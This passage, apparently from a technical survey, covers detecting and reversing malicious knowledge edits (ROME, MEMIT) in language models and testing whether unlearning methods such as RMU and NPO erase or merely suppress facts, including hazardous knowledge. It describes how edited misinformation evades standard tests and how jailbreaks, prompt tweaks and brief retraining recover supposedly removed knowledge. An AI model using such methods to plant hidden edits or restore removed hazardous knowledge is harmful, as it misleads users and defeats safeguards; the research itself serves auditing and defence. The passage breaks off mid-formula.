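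This is a correlation, since the researchers did not alter the circuits to see whether an example became easier to forget. The reference circuits also come from examples on which unlearning had already succeeded or failed, so the score partly measures whether a new example resembles earlier failures. The correlation also holds for unlearning methods other than the one that produced the references, so the score reflects more than a single method's results. But the score had a weak negative correlation (−0.27) with an existing difficulty measure, which records how much an answer's probability changes when the weights are slightly disturbed. At least one of the two must therefore miss much of what makes a fact hard to remove.

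## Can one detect that facts were inserted into a model or removed from it?

Anyone can easily download an open model, use a knowledge-editing method such as ROME to change what it answers about a medicine or a politician, and upload the result as an ordinary improved version. Standard tests of ability are unlikely to reveal the edit. In *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026), Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 62.2% on a set of yes/no questions before a ROME edit inserted misinformation and 61.1% afterwards.

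An auditor might want to show that somebody changed the model, show that a particular fact changed, or recover what the model answered before. All of this is easy with a trusted copy of the original, because comparing the weights reveals any change and the original still gives its old answers. Methods that use crosscoders or activation differences also need such a copy. An auditor who has only the edited model needs separate evidence for each claim.

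### How a rank-one edit works

ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, treats the second weight matrix $W$ of an MLP as a store of keys and values. The key $k$ is the vector that enters this matrix when the model processes the last token of a subject, such as "Needle". The matrix then adds the value $Wk$ to the residual stream.

To insert a fact, ROME computes the subject's key $k_*$ and searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer. It then chooses the matrix $\hat W$ that satisfies $\hat W k_* = v_*$ exactly and otherwise changes the responses to a large sample of other keys as little as possible, in total squared error. The solution is

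$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1} k_*},$$

where $C$ is the sum of $kk^\top$ over the sampled keys. The added term is a column vector times a row vector, so it has rank one.

In two dimensions, let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every key returns itself. The edit should give the key $(1,0)$ the new value $(0,1)$. If the sampled keys make $C$ the identity as well, the required change in value is $(0,1) - (1,0) = (-1,1)$, and

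$$\hat W = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The key $(1,0)$ now returns $(0,1)$, and the key $(0,1)$ still returns $(0,1)$. The output for a key between them also changes. For example, $(0.6, 0.8)$ used to return itself and now returns $(0, 1.4)$, so an edit to one subject can affect similar ones.

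The edit leaves a regular pattern because every row of the added matrix is a multiple of the same vector, here $(1,0)$. Someone who has both versions of the weights can recover this matrix by subtracting one from the other. According to *Reverse-Engineering Model Editing on Language Models* (2026), the rank of the difference generally equals the number of edited facts. An attacker can then compute keys for a list of candidate subjects and score how well each key fits the difference. If a developer used editing to hide private information, the edit itself could reveal the person concerned.

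The mark is harder to see without the original model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (Youssef, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar the rows of an edited matrix are to one another. In GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, more than 80% of the rows in a ROME update point the same way. For one type of fact in GPT-2 XL, the edit raised the average similarity more than 175-fold, which makes the edited layer stand out from the others. In Llama 3, about half of the rows point one way and half the opposite way, like the $-1$ and $1$ in the example, and the average similarity did not rise noticeably.

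In this example, the edit also erases the matrix's old value for the edited key $(1,0)$. It would have produced the same $\hat W$ from any starting matrix that returned $(0,1)$ for the key $(0,1)$, whatever that matrix returned for $(1,0)$. If an auditor can still recover the old answer, it must come from other layers or from what the matrix does with similar keys.

### Checking a particular fact

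Early detection work started with a fact that the auditor already suspected had been edited. In *Has this Fact been Edited?*, Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2024) edited GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with four methods. ROME and its successor MEMIT, which can change many facts at once, calculate the new weights directly. MEND and MALMEN use a separate network trained to predict the weight changes.

For each fact, the researchers gave the edited model a paraphrase of the prompt used for the edit. They recorded the last layer's activations at the final token and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. They then trained a simple classifier (AdaBoost, which combines many small decision trees) on 63 edited and 63 unedited facts. The table gives its F1 score, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of edits it finds. On unedited models, the same procedure scored between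 46 and 50.

| Editing method | Same model and dataset | Instruction-tuned version and a different dataset |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 91–98 | 83–91 |
| MEMIT | 74–89 | 70–77 |
| MEND | 54–81 | not tested |
| MALMEN | 62–76 | 7–64 |

ROME edits are easy to recognise, probably because the model becomes too confident in the inserted answer. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) measured an average probability in GPT-2 XL of 0.045 for the original answers before editing and 0.87 for the inserted answers after a ROME edit. An edit that raised the probability less would be harder to detect. The classifier needs training examples from the editing method it is meant to detect, and *Has this Fact been Edited?* leaves unknown methods and edits made by fine-tuning to future work.

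False alarms would be a problem in a broad search. In the table's best case, 98.6% of the facts the classifier flagged had been edited, and it found 97.4% of the edits. If the test set contained equal numbers of edited and unedited facts, it wrongly flagged about 1.4% of the unedited ones. At that rate, an auditor who checked 100,000 facts to find a single edit would have to look through about 1,400 false alarms.

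### Reading the inserted answer from the weights

Youssef and colleagues removed the need for a list of suspected facts. Their method, EditScope, treats an edited matrix as the input and the inserted answer as the output:

1. Make 600 edits with known answers, each starting from the same original model, and save the edited matrices.
2. Put one of these matrices into the model and feed the model five meaningless tokens, which stay the same throughout.
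3. Train other weights, usually the rest of the edited layer, so that the model responds with the inserted answer.
4. Repeat this with the other matrices, then insert a matrix from an unknown edit and read the model's response.

This gave the right answer for 99.4% of new ROME edits in GPT-2 XL, 97.6% in GPT-J, 96.5% in Llama 3 and 91.2% in Qwen2.5. Accuracy was at least 87% for types of fact absent from the training edits. The prompt contains no information about the edit, so the answer must come from the matrix.

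If EditScope returns "Glasgow", the auditor knows the inserted answer but not the subject of the fact or its relation to Glasgow. A separate classifier predicts the relation, such as "headquarters" or "mother tongue". It chose correctly among 30 relations for 65% of edits in GPT-2 XL but only 27% in Llama 3, where guessing gives about 4%. Neither method identifies the subject.

EditScope also assumes that the layer was edited. It was trained only on edited matrices, so it would presumably produce some answer for an unedited one. The auditor first has to establish that the layer was edited, and must know the editing method well enough to make the 600 training edits.

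### Undoing an edit without knowing it

To reverse an edit, Youssef and colleagues use the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one components in order of strength:

$$\hat W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, a_i b_i^\top, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

The vectors $a_i$ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the $b_i$. A ROME edit is a strong rank-one addition, so it should dominate the first few components. Deleting the first $k$ components should remove the edit, even if nobody knows what it was.

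In GPT-2 XL, the first component was almost parallel to the edit, with a cosine similarity of 0.98. The similarity was 0.77 in GPT-J and only 0.20 in Llama 3, where the edit was spread over several components. The researchers tested the deletion on 310 edits per model and compared the next token with the original model's.

| Model | Matches the original after deleting 1 component | Matches the original after deleting 15 | Still gives the inserted answer after deleting 15 |
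|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 87% | 94% | 1% |
| GPT-J | 32% | 79% | 2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 80% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32% | 63% | 25% |

An auditor who lacks the original model cannot compare against it to choose the best $k$, but deleting 15 components is close to the best choice for all four models. Llama 3 also did about as well on six standard tasks after the deletion as before it.

Removing the inserted answer is easier than restoring the old one. After an edit had moved the Hellenic Army's headquarters to Glasgow, the repaired GPT-2 XL again answered Athens. For the country of "National Highway 45", the original model answered Georgia, the edit inserted Venezuela, and the repaired model answered Mexico. In Qwen2.5, the repair failed to remove an inserted answer, and the model still named Nissan as the maker of the BMW 5 Series. Without the original model, an auditor cannot tell from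 the output alone whether Athens or Mexico is the recovered answer.

In the two-dimensional example, this method also removes the correct response to $(0,1)$, because the matrix $\hat W$ has only one non-zero component and the method deletes it. The edited matrix in GPT-2 XL has 1,600 components, so deleting 15 does much less damage.

Deleting components of a layer can also reveal that the layer was edited. Youssef and colleagues gave models 100 unrelated Wikipedia passages, deleted between 0 and 15 components, and counted the different five-token continuations. Edited layers produced more different continuations on average than unedited ones, with 2.46 against 1.37 in GPT-J and 1.84 against 1.36 in Llama 3. These are averages, and an auditor would still need a threshold with an acceptable rate of false alarms.

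If a model contains both useful and harmful edits, deleting whole components removes both. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead shrink individual entries within the strongest components. They train the amount of shrinkage so that the model's answers about the chosen facts approach those it gives with the components deleted, while penalising effects on tokens other than the last token of the subject.

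In one test, Llama 3 received 100 ROME edits, and the aim was to reverse 50 of them. Deleting whole components made the model match the original on 79% of the chosen facts but preserved only 31% of the other 50 edits. The selective method matched the original on 76% and preserved 84%. Editing the chosen facts back did slightly better in this case, with 76% and 91%, though it preserved fewer of the other edits in most tests on a second dataset. Both methods need a detector to supply the list of facts to reverse.

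### Where the linear algebra stops helping

A thousand edits to one matrix generally change it by a matrix of rank 1,000, which a few strong components can't capture. When Youssef and colleagues tried to reverse 1,000 MEMIT edits at once, the best match with the original answers was 59% in GPT-J, 67% in Mistral and 47% in Qwen2.5. To reach these figures, they had to delete 105, 490 and 1,065 components respectively from each edited matrix.

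A single edit can also leave only a weak trace. AlphaEdit restricts its changes to directions that the preserved knowledge does not use, which makes the inserted answer less dominant. EditScope identified only 2 to 3% of these answers. Reversal still restored 64% of the original answers in Llama 3, but only after deleting 2,162 of the 4,096 components in each edited matrix. This removes over half of each matrix and relies on the rest of the network to produce the answer, so it does little to locate the edit.

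Ordinary fine-tuning should be harder still to trace in this way. The gradient from one token is also a column times a row, but a training run adds up the gradients from thousands of tokens, with different keys and different errors. Optimisers such as Adam also rescale each weight separately, based on the gradients of earlier batches, so the total change is no longer a sum of one rank-one matrix per token. LoRA does produce a low-rank change, so low rank alone cannot distinguish a deliberate edit from an ordinary adapter.

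Training after an edit changes the same matrices again. A strong edit might still be detectable, but EditScope and component deletion were tested on models straight after editing. The transfer test in *Has this Fact been Edited?* doesn't settle the question either, because its facts were edited into models that had already been instruction-tuned. This is a serious gap, since someone could try to hide an edit by training the model a little more.

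### Where does the old answer come from?

Reversing an edit often restores the old answer, even though the old value is missing from the edited matrix. Holmov and colleagues argue that this happens because ROME and MEMIT suppress knowledge without overwriting it. They trained a single mask, which sets a fixed pattern of weights to zero, on 3,000 edits with known original answers, then applied it to 1,700 other edits.

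The masks removed between 4.5% and 15.3% of the weights in the layer. In three models, for edits not used to create the mask, the original answer was more probable than the inserted one in 68 to 82% of cases after masking, compared with at most 7% before. Since the mask only removes weights and was created without these subjects, it is very unlikely to have supplied the original answers.

Holmov and colleagues also measured the contributions of attention and MLPs separately in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2. After an edit, later attention modules favoured the inserted answer much more strongly, while later MLPs treated old and new answers much as before. Applying the mask removed most of this increase in attention's contribution. When they kept the mask in place during new edits, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They call the masked weights necessary for editing, but the 38% success rate suggests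 that some edits can work without them.

Changing only the input can bring back an edited model's earlier answers. In *The Truth Beneath the Tokens*, Baser, Yeo and colleagues (2026) trained a reusable addition to the input that does this. Across three models and five editing methods, the addition recovered 80% of the facts not used to train it. This fits the hypothesis, suggested by Hase and colleagues' editing experiments, that other parts of the network still hold the original fact. It also means the fact can be recovered even where the weights show no clear sign of an edit.

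### Traces of unlearning

Unlearning also leaves traces, even though it inserts no new answer. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to distinguish a model from its unlearned version, and report over 90% accuracy even on questions unrelated to the forgotten material. They tested two methods of removing hazardous knowledge. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text towards a fixed random vector, and NPO trains the model away from its original answers. The classifiers received either the model's written answers or its activations just before the output layer.

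The following results for each unlearning method come from a machine-written summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, so they deserve some caution. A classifier that read the model's text detected NPO with 99 to 100% accuracy on Zephyr-7B, because NPO degrades answers in general. RMU was much harder to detect this way. On general-knowledge questions, the text classifier was right 54% of the time for Zephyr-7B (barely better than guessing), 79% for Llama 3.1 8B and 96% for Yi-34B. Classifiers that used activations were generally more than 90% accurate on unrelated questions.

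The classifier's training data has to include questions about the forgotten subject. For RMU on Llama 3.1 8B, training only on hazardous questions gave 95% accuracy on such questions but 52% on general knowledge. The training set was therefore split evenly between the two kinds of question. An auditor can test a model with harmless questions, but to train the classifier they need some idea of the forgotten subject and both original and unlearned versions of a model.

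It is less clear how well a detector works on a model other than the one it was trained on. Chen and colleagues describe strong generalisation on their conference poster, but according to the summary, a classifier trained on Llama 3.1 8B transferred poorly. If the classifiers are only given an original model and its unlearned version, they may also be detecting that training changed the model, rather than unlearning in particular. Comparing unlearned models with harmlessly fine-tuned ones would test this.

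Correctly detecting that knowledge was removed from a model does not show whether that knowledge is still there. Rupa and Andy (2026), in *Probe-Geometry Alignment*, test separately whether a model still encodes a particular passage. In a small transformer that had memorised one sentence, their probe remained perfectly accurate after they edited the weights to suppress the sentence.

An auditor or attacker can also try to identify the examples a developer tried to remove, known as the forget set. Deepak, Mou and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, examined 258 models and four unlearning methods, and identified examples from the forget set with up to 99% accuracy. The method requires candidate examples to test, so it does not reconstruct unknown text from the model. But it can still leak information about someone who asked a company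 to delete their data, because recognising their record as part of the forget set reveals that the company had trained on it.

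## After unlearning, is the knowledge erased or only no longer expressed?

To explain the difference between erasing a fact and suppressing it, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948. Suppose that the true year were 1949 and that all the training data gave that year. Training would then have produced slightly different weights. An unlearning method has erased the fact if nobody could work out from the unlearned weights which of the two years the model had learned. With $\theta$ for the trained weights, $U$ for the unlearning method and $Y$ for the correct answer, the condition is

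$$I\big(U(\theta);\, Y\big) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. If the weights still reveal the year but the model no longer gives it, unlearning has only suppressed the fact.

Nobody can calculate this for a real language model, because it would mean training the model many times on data with different facts. The common unlearning methods aren't designed to minimise it either. Their loss functions depend only on the model's outputs or activations, so each method could minimise its loss without erasing anything.

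### What unlearning methods optimise

*Gradient difference* reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

Both terms on the right use the usual prediction loss. With $\alpha = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent, which has no natural stopping point. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) show in *Negative Preference Optimization* that the gradient does not shrink once an answer is improbable, so training keeps changing the weights until the model produces gibberish. The loss rewards any change that makes the forget-set text less probable, including a small change near the output that leaves the stored fact intact.

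*Negative preference optimisation* (NPO) is Zhang, Lin and colleagues' remedy for this collapse. They start from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, and drop the preferred answer from each pair. The forget-set answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ remains as the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

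Here $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under the original, and $\beta$ is a constant that the developer chooses. The gradient is the same as in gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight

$$w = \frac{2\,\pi_\theta^\beta}{\pi_\theta^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}^\beta}.$$

With $\beta = 1$, the weight is 1 at the start, 0.18 once the answer is ten times less probable, and 0.02 once it is a hundred times less probable. This drop in weight protects the rest of the model, but training also mostly stops acting on a fact once the model no longer gives it as an answer.

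Training a model to answer *"I don't know"* minimises $-\mathbb{E}[\log \pi_\theta(\tilde y \mid x)]$, where $\tilde y$ is the new reply. The original answer doesn't appear in this formula. It becomes less probable only because the model now begins its reply differently, so the model would probably still complete the old answer if given its first few words.

*RMU* works on activations. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, the method pushes the activations on forget-set text $x_f$ towards a fixed random vector $cu$ and pulls those on retain-set text $x_r$ back to the original model's values:

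$$\lVert h_\ell(x_f) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert h_\ell(x_r) - h_\ell^{\text{ref}}(x_r)\rVert^2.$$

*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) describes RMU as still one of the most widely used unlearning methods and reports that it collapses all forget-set activations to a single point, so a probe should find little in them. But the weights that store the facts may be intact, and the model could use them again if something stopped the collapse.

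*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of training on ten of TOFU's fictitious authors, using a score intended to measure how much of a text a model's weights still hold. In Llama 2 7B, the forget set scored 0.77 before unlearning. Training on replacement answers raised this to 0.84, which is consistent with the old answer being missing from that loss. NPO lowered it to 0.08 and RMU to 0. However, the retain set's score also fell, from 0.83 to 0.17 with NPO and 0.13 with RMU, so some of this forgetting was general damage.

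### Restoring parts of the original model

In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) asked whether the effect of unlearning comes from changes to the value vectors of the MLPs, to the input-dependent coefficients that multiply them, or to the information that attention brings in.

The researchers used gradient difference and DPO to make Llama 2 7B Chat and OLMo 7B forget ten well-known concepts each, such as Harry Potter. They then put back one kind of component from the original model, five layers at a time, and measured how far the output scores (logits) returned to the original ones:

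$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error after restoring}}{\text{squared error before restoring}}.$$

| Restored from the original model | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Value vectors | Below 0.001 in every layer |
| Attention outputs, middle or late layers | Above 0.3 |
| MLP coefficients, last two or three layers | 0.8 or higher |
| Coefficients and attention outputs together | Above 0.9 at best |

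Restoring the value vectors had no effect, presumably because unlearning had hardly changed them. Hong, Zou and colleagues conclude that the stored knowledge survives and that unlearning changes how the model retrieves it.

The high scores for coefficients are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Coefficients are activations, and the restored ones came from a model that still produced the answer. In the last few layers, such activations nearly determine the output. The patching experiment behind TULIP produced correct answers in a model that had not been trained on the facts by copying in activations from one that had. So restoring coefficients might give a recovery of 0.8 even if the knowledge had been completely erased.

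The experiment also doesn't identify which weights changed, because coefficients in the late layers depend on all the layers before them. Wang and colleagues compared the gradient of the unlearning loss with the gradient of the model's performance and found that gradient ascent had its largest effect in the early layers. Both results can be right if small changes in the early layers alter the coefficients in the late ones.

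### Concept vectors in the weights

The test by Hong, Yu and colleagues, published in final form in November 2025, reads value vectors directly from the weights, so it uses no activations from the original model. A value vector has as many dimensions as the residual stream, so the model's output layer can turn it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, much as the logit lens does with activations. For one vector in layer 20 of Llama 2 7B Chat, the top tokens include "Harry", "Hog", "wand" and "magic".

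In the first version of *Intrinsic Evaluation of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (2024), the researchers chose these concept vectors by first having GPT-4 rate how clearly each candidate's top tokens pointed to one concept. They picked vectors for specific concepts from the highest-rated candidates. They then added noise to each vector and kept it only if the model's answers about that concept changed substantially while its answers about other concepts stayed similar. This left 285 vectors in two models.

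Gradient ascent, gradient difference, DPO and NPO all changed the model's answers but barely changed the concept vectors, which had a cosine similarity of 0.999 to their original values. The top 200 tokens before and after unlearning had an overlap of at least 0.96, where 1 means identical lists. A version of the editing method MEMIT adapted for removal changed the vectors more, lowering the overlap to between 0.59 and 0.81.

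Almost any short round of fine-tuning moves each weight only slightly, so a similarity of 0.999 would be unsurprising. The similarity also doesn't show that the model can still use the vector, because a change elsewhere may cancel the vector's contribution. But a model that had never been trained on text about Harry Potter would be unlikely to have a vector for "Hog" and "wand". Anyone who inspects the weights after unlearning can tell that the original model contained knowledge of the books, so the erasure is incomplete by Deeb and Roger's definition.

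For comparison, the researchers destroyed a single concept vector with noise and then applied gradient ascent to that vector alone. The overlap in top tokens fell to about 0.02 in Llama and 0.01 in OLMo. Llama's answers changed less. On a scale where 1 means the same answers as before, they scored 0.46 on questions about the concept and 0.53 on unrelated questions, so on average the damage was not very selective. Gradient difference changed the answers more, with scores of 0.13 and 0.24. Other weights evidently hold information about these concepts too.

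The method did better in a test with ten selected concepts and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's restrictions. With settings that kept the score on unrelated questions at 0.7 to 0.8, jailbreaks could not raise the score on the removed concept above 0.05. Models unlearned with ordinary methods were much easier to jailbreak when performance on unrelated questions had suffered similar damage.

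Some jailbreaks also increased the coefficients of the concept vectors. The average coefficient was 2.50 in the original Llama model, 2.14 after gradient difference and 1.42 after DPO. One jailbreak prompt raised these to 3.34, 3.07 and 2.03. The prompt had a similar effect on the original model, so it doesn't specifically reverse the unlearning, though the results are consistent with the idea that unlearning lowers a vector's coefficient and a jailbreak raises it again. A jailbreak in another language lowered all three coefficients.

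Unlearning may also make a model less sensitive to the words in a question that used to lead to the answer. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) measured the importance of each word in a prompt by removing it and recording how much the probability of the answer changed. They compared the most important words before and after unlearning, for six methods and three models. On questions about news articles, these words stayed largely the same in 70% of cases where the model still knew the answer, but in only 35% of cases where the model had forgotten it.

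Emphasising the original key words in the prompt recovered 51% of the forgotten answers about news and 31% of those about Harry Potter, averaged over the six methods. The weights did not change, so retraining cannot have restored these answers. However, the researchers tried several variants of each prompt, which gave the model several chances to guess correctly. Running the same test on a retain-only model would show how many of the recovered answers were lucky guesses.

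### An audit that splits information into parts

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, train probes to recognise whether a text belongs to the forget set. Let $Y$ be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't, and let $B$ and $U$ be the activations for that text in the original and the unlearned model. The audit divides what the two models together reveal about $Y$ into four parts:

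$$I(Y; B, U) = I_{\text{unique}}^{B} + I_{\text{unique}}^{U} + I_{\text{redundant}} + I_{\text{synergistic}}.$$

Suppose $Y$ is a coin toss, which contains one bit of information. If $B$ and $U$ each contain a copy of the result, that bit is redundant, because either one is enough to recover it. If $B$ contains the result and $U$ is random noise, the bit is unique to $B$. If $B$ is a second, unrelated coin toss and $U$ records whether the two tosses match, $Y$ can be recovered only by using both, so the bit is synergistic.

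Information unique to the original model counts as unlearned, and redundant information counts as residual knowledge. To estimate the redundant part, the researchers train one linear probe on each model's final-layer activations and require the two probes to make the same predictions. The better these matching predictions are, the more information both models share. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and TOFU's authors, the results in bits were as follows, with the sum of the two parts added:

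| Unlearning method | Unlearned | Residual | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Gradient difference | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| NPO | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.74 |
| SimNPO | 0.67 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| RMU | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.89 |
| None (retain-only model) | – | 0.002 | – |

By definition, the unlearned and residual parts add up to everything the original model reveals about $Y$. That total should be the same in every row, since all the methods started from the same model, but it ranges from 0.63 to 0.89, so the individual figures are less exact than they look. The methods ranked in the same order on a Gemma and a Qwen model. Residual knowledge correlated with the success of two known attacks on unlearned models (0.45 to 0.71), more strongly than a standard test for whether a model saw a text in training did.

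On TOFU, a difference between the texts alone cannot explain residual values of 0.07 to 0.45. If forget-set texts have different subjects or phrasing from the other texts, a probe could separate them in any model, including one that never trained on them. The retain-only model controls for this, and it scored only 0.002 to 0.003 bits across the three model families. Goel and colleagues report similar residual values on MUSE, a benchmark of real news articles and Harry Potter material, but give no retain-only result there. The probe may therefore be detecting only a difference in style on MUSE, where the texts are less uniform than TOFU's generated biographies.

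Even on TOFU, the control leaves another explanation open. Unlearning treats forget-set texts differently from all others, which may leave a mark that a probe can read. The audit would count this mark as residual knowledge if a probe could also recognise the forget set in the original model, because redundancy depends on what a probe can read from each model, not on how the information got there. The control can't rule this out because the retain-only model never went through unlearning and so has no such mark. RMU's low score is some evidence against this explanation, since pushing all forget-set activations to one point should leave an especially clear mark. Applying the same unlearning methods to the retain-only model would be a better test.

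The audit also measures whether a probe can recognise a question as belonging to the forget set, not whether it can recover the answer, such as an author's birthplace. The result shows that most of these methods fail the retain-only standard, because they leave the model's activations different from those of a model that never saw the data, but it doesn't show that the facts survive.

### A network small enough to read

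In a sufficiently small network, researchers can look at the stored knowledge itself. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, trained two-layer networks to evaluate logical formulas such as

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7 \wedge x_8) \vee \dots$$

The network should output "true" if all the variables in at least one clause (a pair of brackets) are true. Each clause stands for a concept. After training, some neurons have large positive weights for exactly the variables in one clause, and others suppress false positives. A researcher can therefore find a clause from the first layer's weights.

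Kodama and colleagues used three methods to make these networks unlearn a clause. Gradient ascent raised the loss on examples of the clause. The task-vector method trained a copy of the network further on the clause, then subtracted the resulting change in weights from the original weights. Distillation trained a new network to imitate the original on data without the clause. All three methods produced a network that no longer recognised the clause but still recognised the others.

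The researchers then retrained each network for up to 60 passes through some data, and counted a clause as recovered once the network recognised 80% of its examples. The distance in the table measures how much the direction of the weights that encoded the clause differs before and after unlearning. A distance of 0 means the same direction, and 1 means unrelated directions.

| Method | Distance | Retrained on the forgotten clause | Retrained on all clauses | Retrained on other clauses only |
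|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.00 | 7 passes | 9 passes | 37 passes, in 46% of runs |
| Task vector | 0.00–0.02 | 10 passes | 10 passes | 14 passes, in 83% of runs |
| Distillation | About 1 | 17 passes | Never | Never |

Gradient ascent and the task vector stopped the model from expressing the clause, but the model still encoded it, and training on unrelated clauses often restored it. This recovery is the clearest evidence of suppression in any of these experiments, because the unrelated data could not have taught the clause again.

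Distillation is the only one of the three that seems to have erased the clause. The distilled network did not recover it when trained on unrelated data, which is better evidence than the distance of 1, since a newly trained network may encode every clause differently, including those it keeps. But the distilled network also failed to learn the clause from data that included it, so it may just have been bad at learning new clauses. Distillation also resembles training a retain-only model, which developers of large models are trying to avoid.

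To explain why retraining on unrelated clauses restored a forgotten one, Kodama and colleagues compared the direction in which retraining moved the weights with the direction back to the original network. The two were almost parallel, which suggests that retraining undoes the unlearning rather than disturbing it at random. However, the weights for clauses that the network had never forgotten moved in much the same way, so the shift may be a general one that happens to restore the forgotten clause. They leave it to future work to determine whether large language models behave similarly.

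### Relearning some facts and testing others

A count of retraining steps is hard to interpret because no obvious number separates recovery from fresh learning. If a model relearns a birthday after seeing it ten times, it may have recovered a hidden memory or just memorised the birthday again. Deeb and Roger solve this problem by testing the model on facts that do not appear in the retraining data.

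They take a set of independent facts, so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. After the model has unlearned all of them, they retrain it on one part, $T$, and test it on the other part, $V$. In each of their experiments, $T$ contains 628 questions and $V$ contains 157. If accuracy on $V$ rises well above chance, the answers must have come from the model's weights, since $T$ doesn't contain them. The idea is that many methods train a model to withhold a kind of fact in general, and retraining on $T$ undoes this for $V$ as well.

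The researchers mainly used Llama 3 8B, with four datasets. Three tested answers the model had learned in pretraining: the years of major twentieth-century events, questions from a general-knowledge test, and hazardous knowledge. For the fourth, they fine-tuned the model on random birth years for invented people. They used ordinary sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a model could not pass merely by forgetting one format.

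They tested gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, at strengths that cost the model no more than 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. The main result is a ratio:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the unlearned model after retraining on } T}{\text{accuracy on } V \text{ of the original model after retraining on } T}.$$

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This slightly overstates the recovery because guessing among four options gives 25%. For example, if the original model scored 80%, a rate of 88% would mean a score of 70.4%, which is about 83% of the original's margin over guessing. By either measure, most of the knowledge was still there. Retraining still recovered much of what the model had seemed to forget when the researchers made RMU so strong that accuracy on the retain set fell to 25%, so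 the knowledge did not survive merely because the method was preserving other knowledge.

On the invented birth years, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but gradient difference and training on wrong answers had rates below 35%. Since the original model cannot score above 100%, those two models must have answered fewer than 35% of the questions correctly. As a control, Deeb and Roger retrained a model that had never learned the birth years, and it answered at most 31.2% correctly. The facts in $T$ therefore barely help with those in $V$, and the two unlearned models did little better than a model with nothing to recover.

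This result would be wrong if the test missed well-hidden knowledge, so they also built a model that they knew still had the knowledge. They taught it the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they applied unlearning only to the second half, with other people's birth years as the retain set, so the model had to hide some people's birth years and not others'. Accuracy on the forget set fell to 35%, and retraining on $T$ raised it to 83% on the held-out facts. The test can therefore detect quite selective hiding. It could still fail if a method hid each fact in a separate part of the network, because uncovering the facts in $T$ would then not uncover those in $V$.

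Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds knowledge in a shallow way that is easy to reverse, though they tried only one dataset with knowledge added this way. If the pattern is general, TOFU and other benchmarks that add facts by fine-tuning make unlearning look more thorough than it would be for knowledge from pretraining, which is what developers usually want to remove.

The relearning test and the information audit also give conflicting results for RMU. In the audit, RMU left the least residual knowledge of any method, but on the invented birth years it was the only method that left most of the knowledge recoverable. The models and data differ, but this is what one would expect from RMU's loss function, which scrambles the activations that a probe reads but leaves weights that can produce the answers again after a little retraining.

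## How far can a test of erasure be trusted?

The conflicting results for RMU mean that the information audit and the relearning test cannot both be good measures of erasure. Researchers can check such tests on models whose training history they know. They can also check whether a test predicts what later retraining will bring back, and whether it still works on a model trained to pass it.

### Measuring depth by patching

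*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee and colleagues, May 2026) presents the Unlearning Depth Score (UDS), which estimates how much of a fact remains at each layer. To compute it, the full model, the retain-only model and the unlearned model all receive the same question and correct answer, such as "Ji-Yeon Park was born in Seoul, South Korea". Only the tokens of "Seoul, South Korea" count towards the score, because a model can often predict the rest of the sentence without encoding the fact.

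The baseline stage looks for layers where the full model holds something that the retain-only model lacks. The researchers copy the retain-only model's activations at layer $\ell$ into the full model and let the full model finish. If $s_t$ is the log-probability that the full model normally gives to answer token $t$, and $s_{t,\ell}^{\text{ret}}$ is the log-probability after the copy, the average drop over the $T$ answer tokens is

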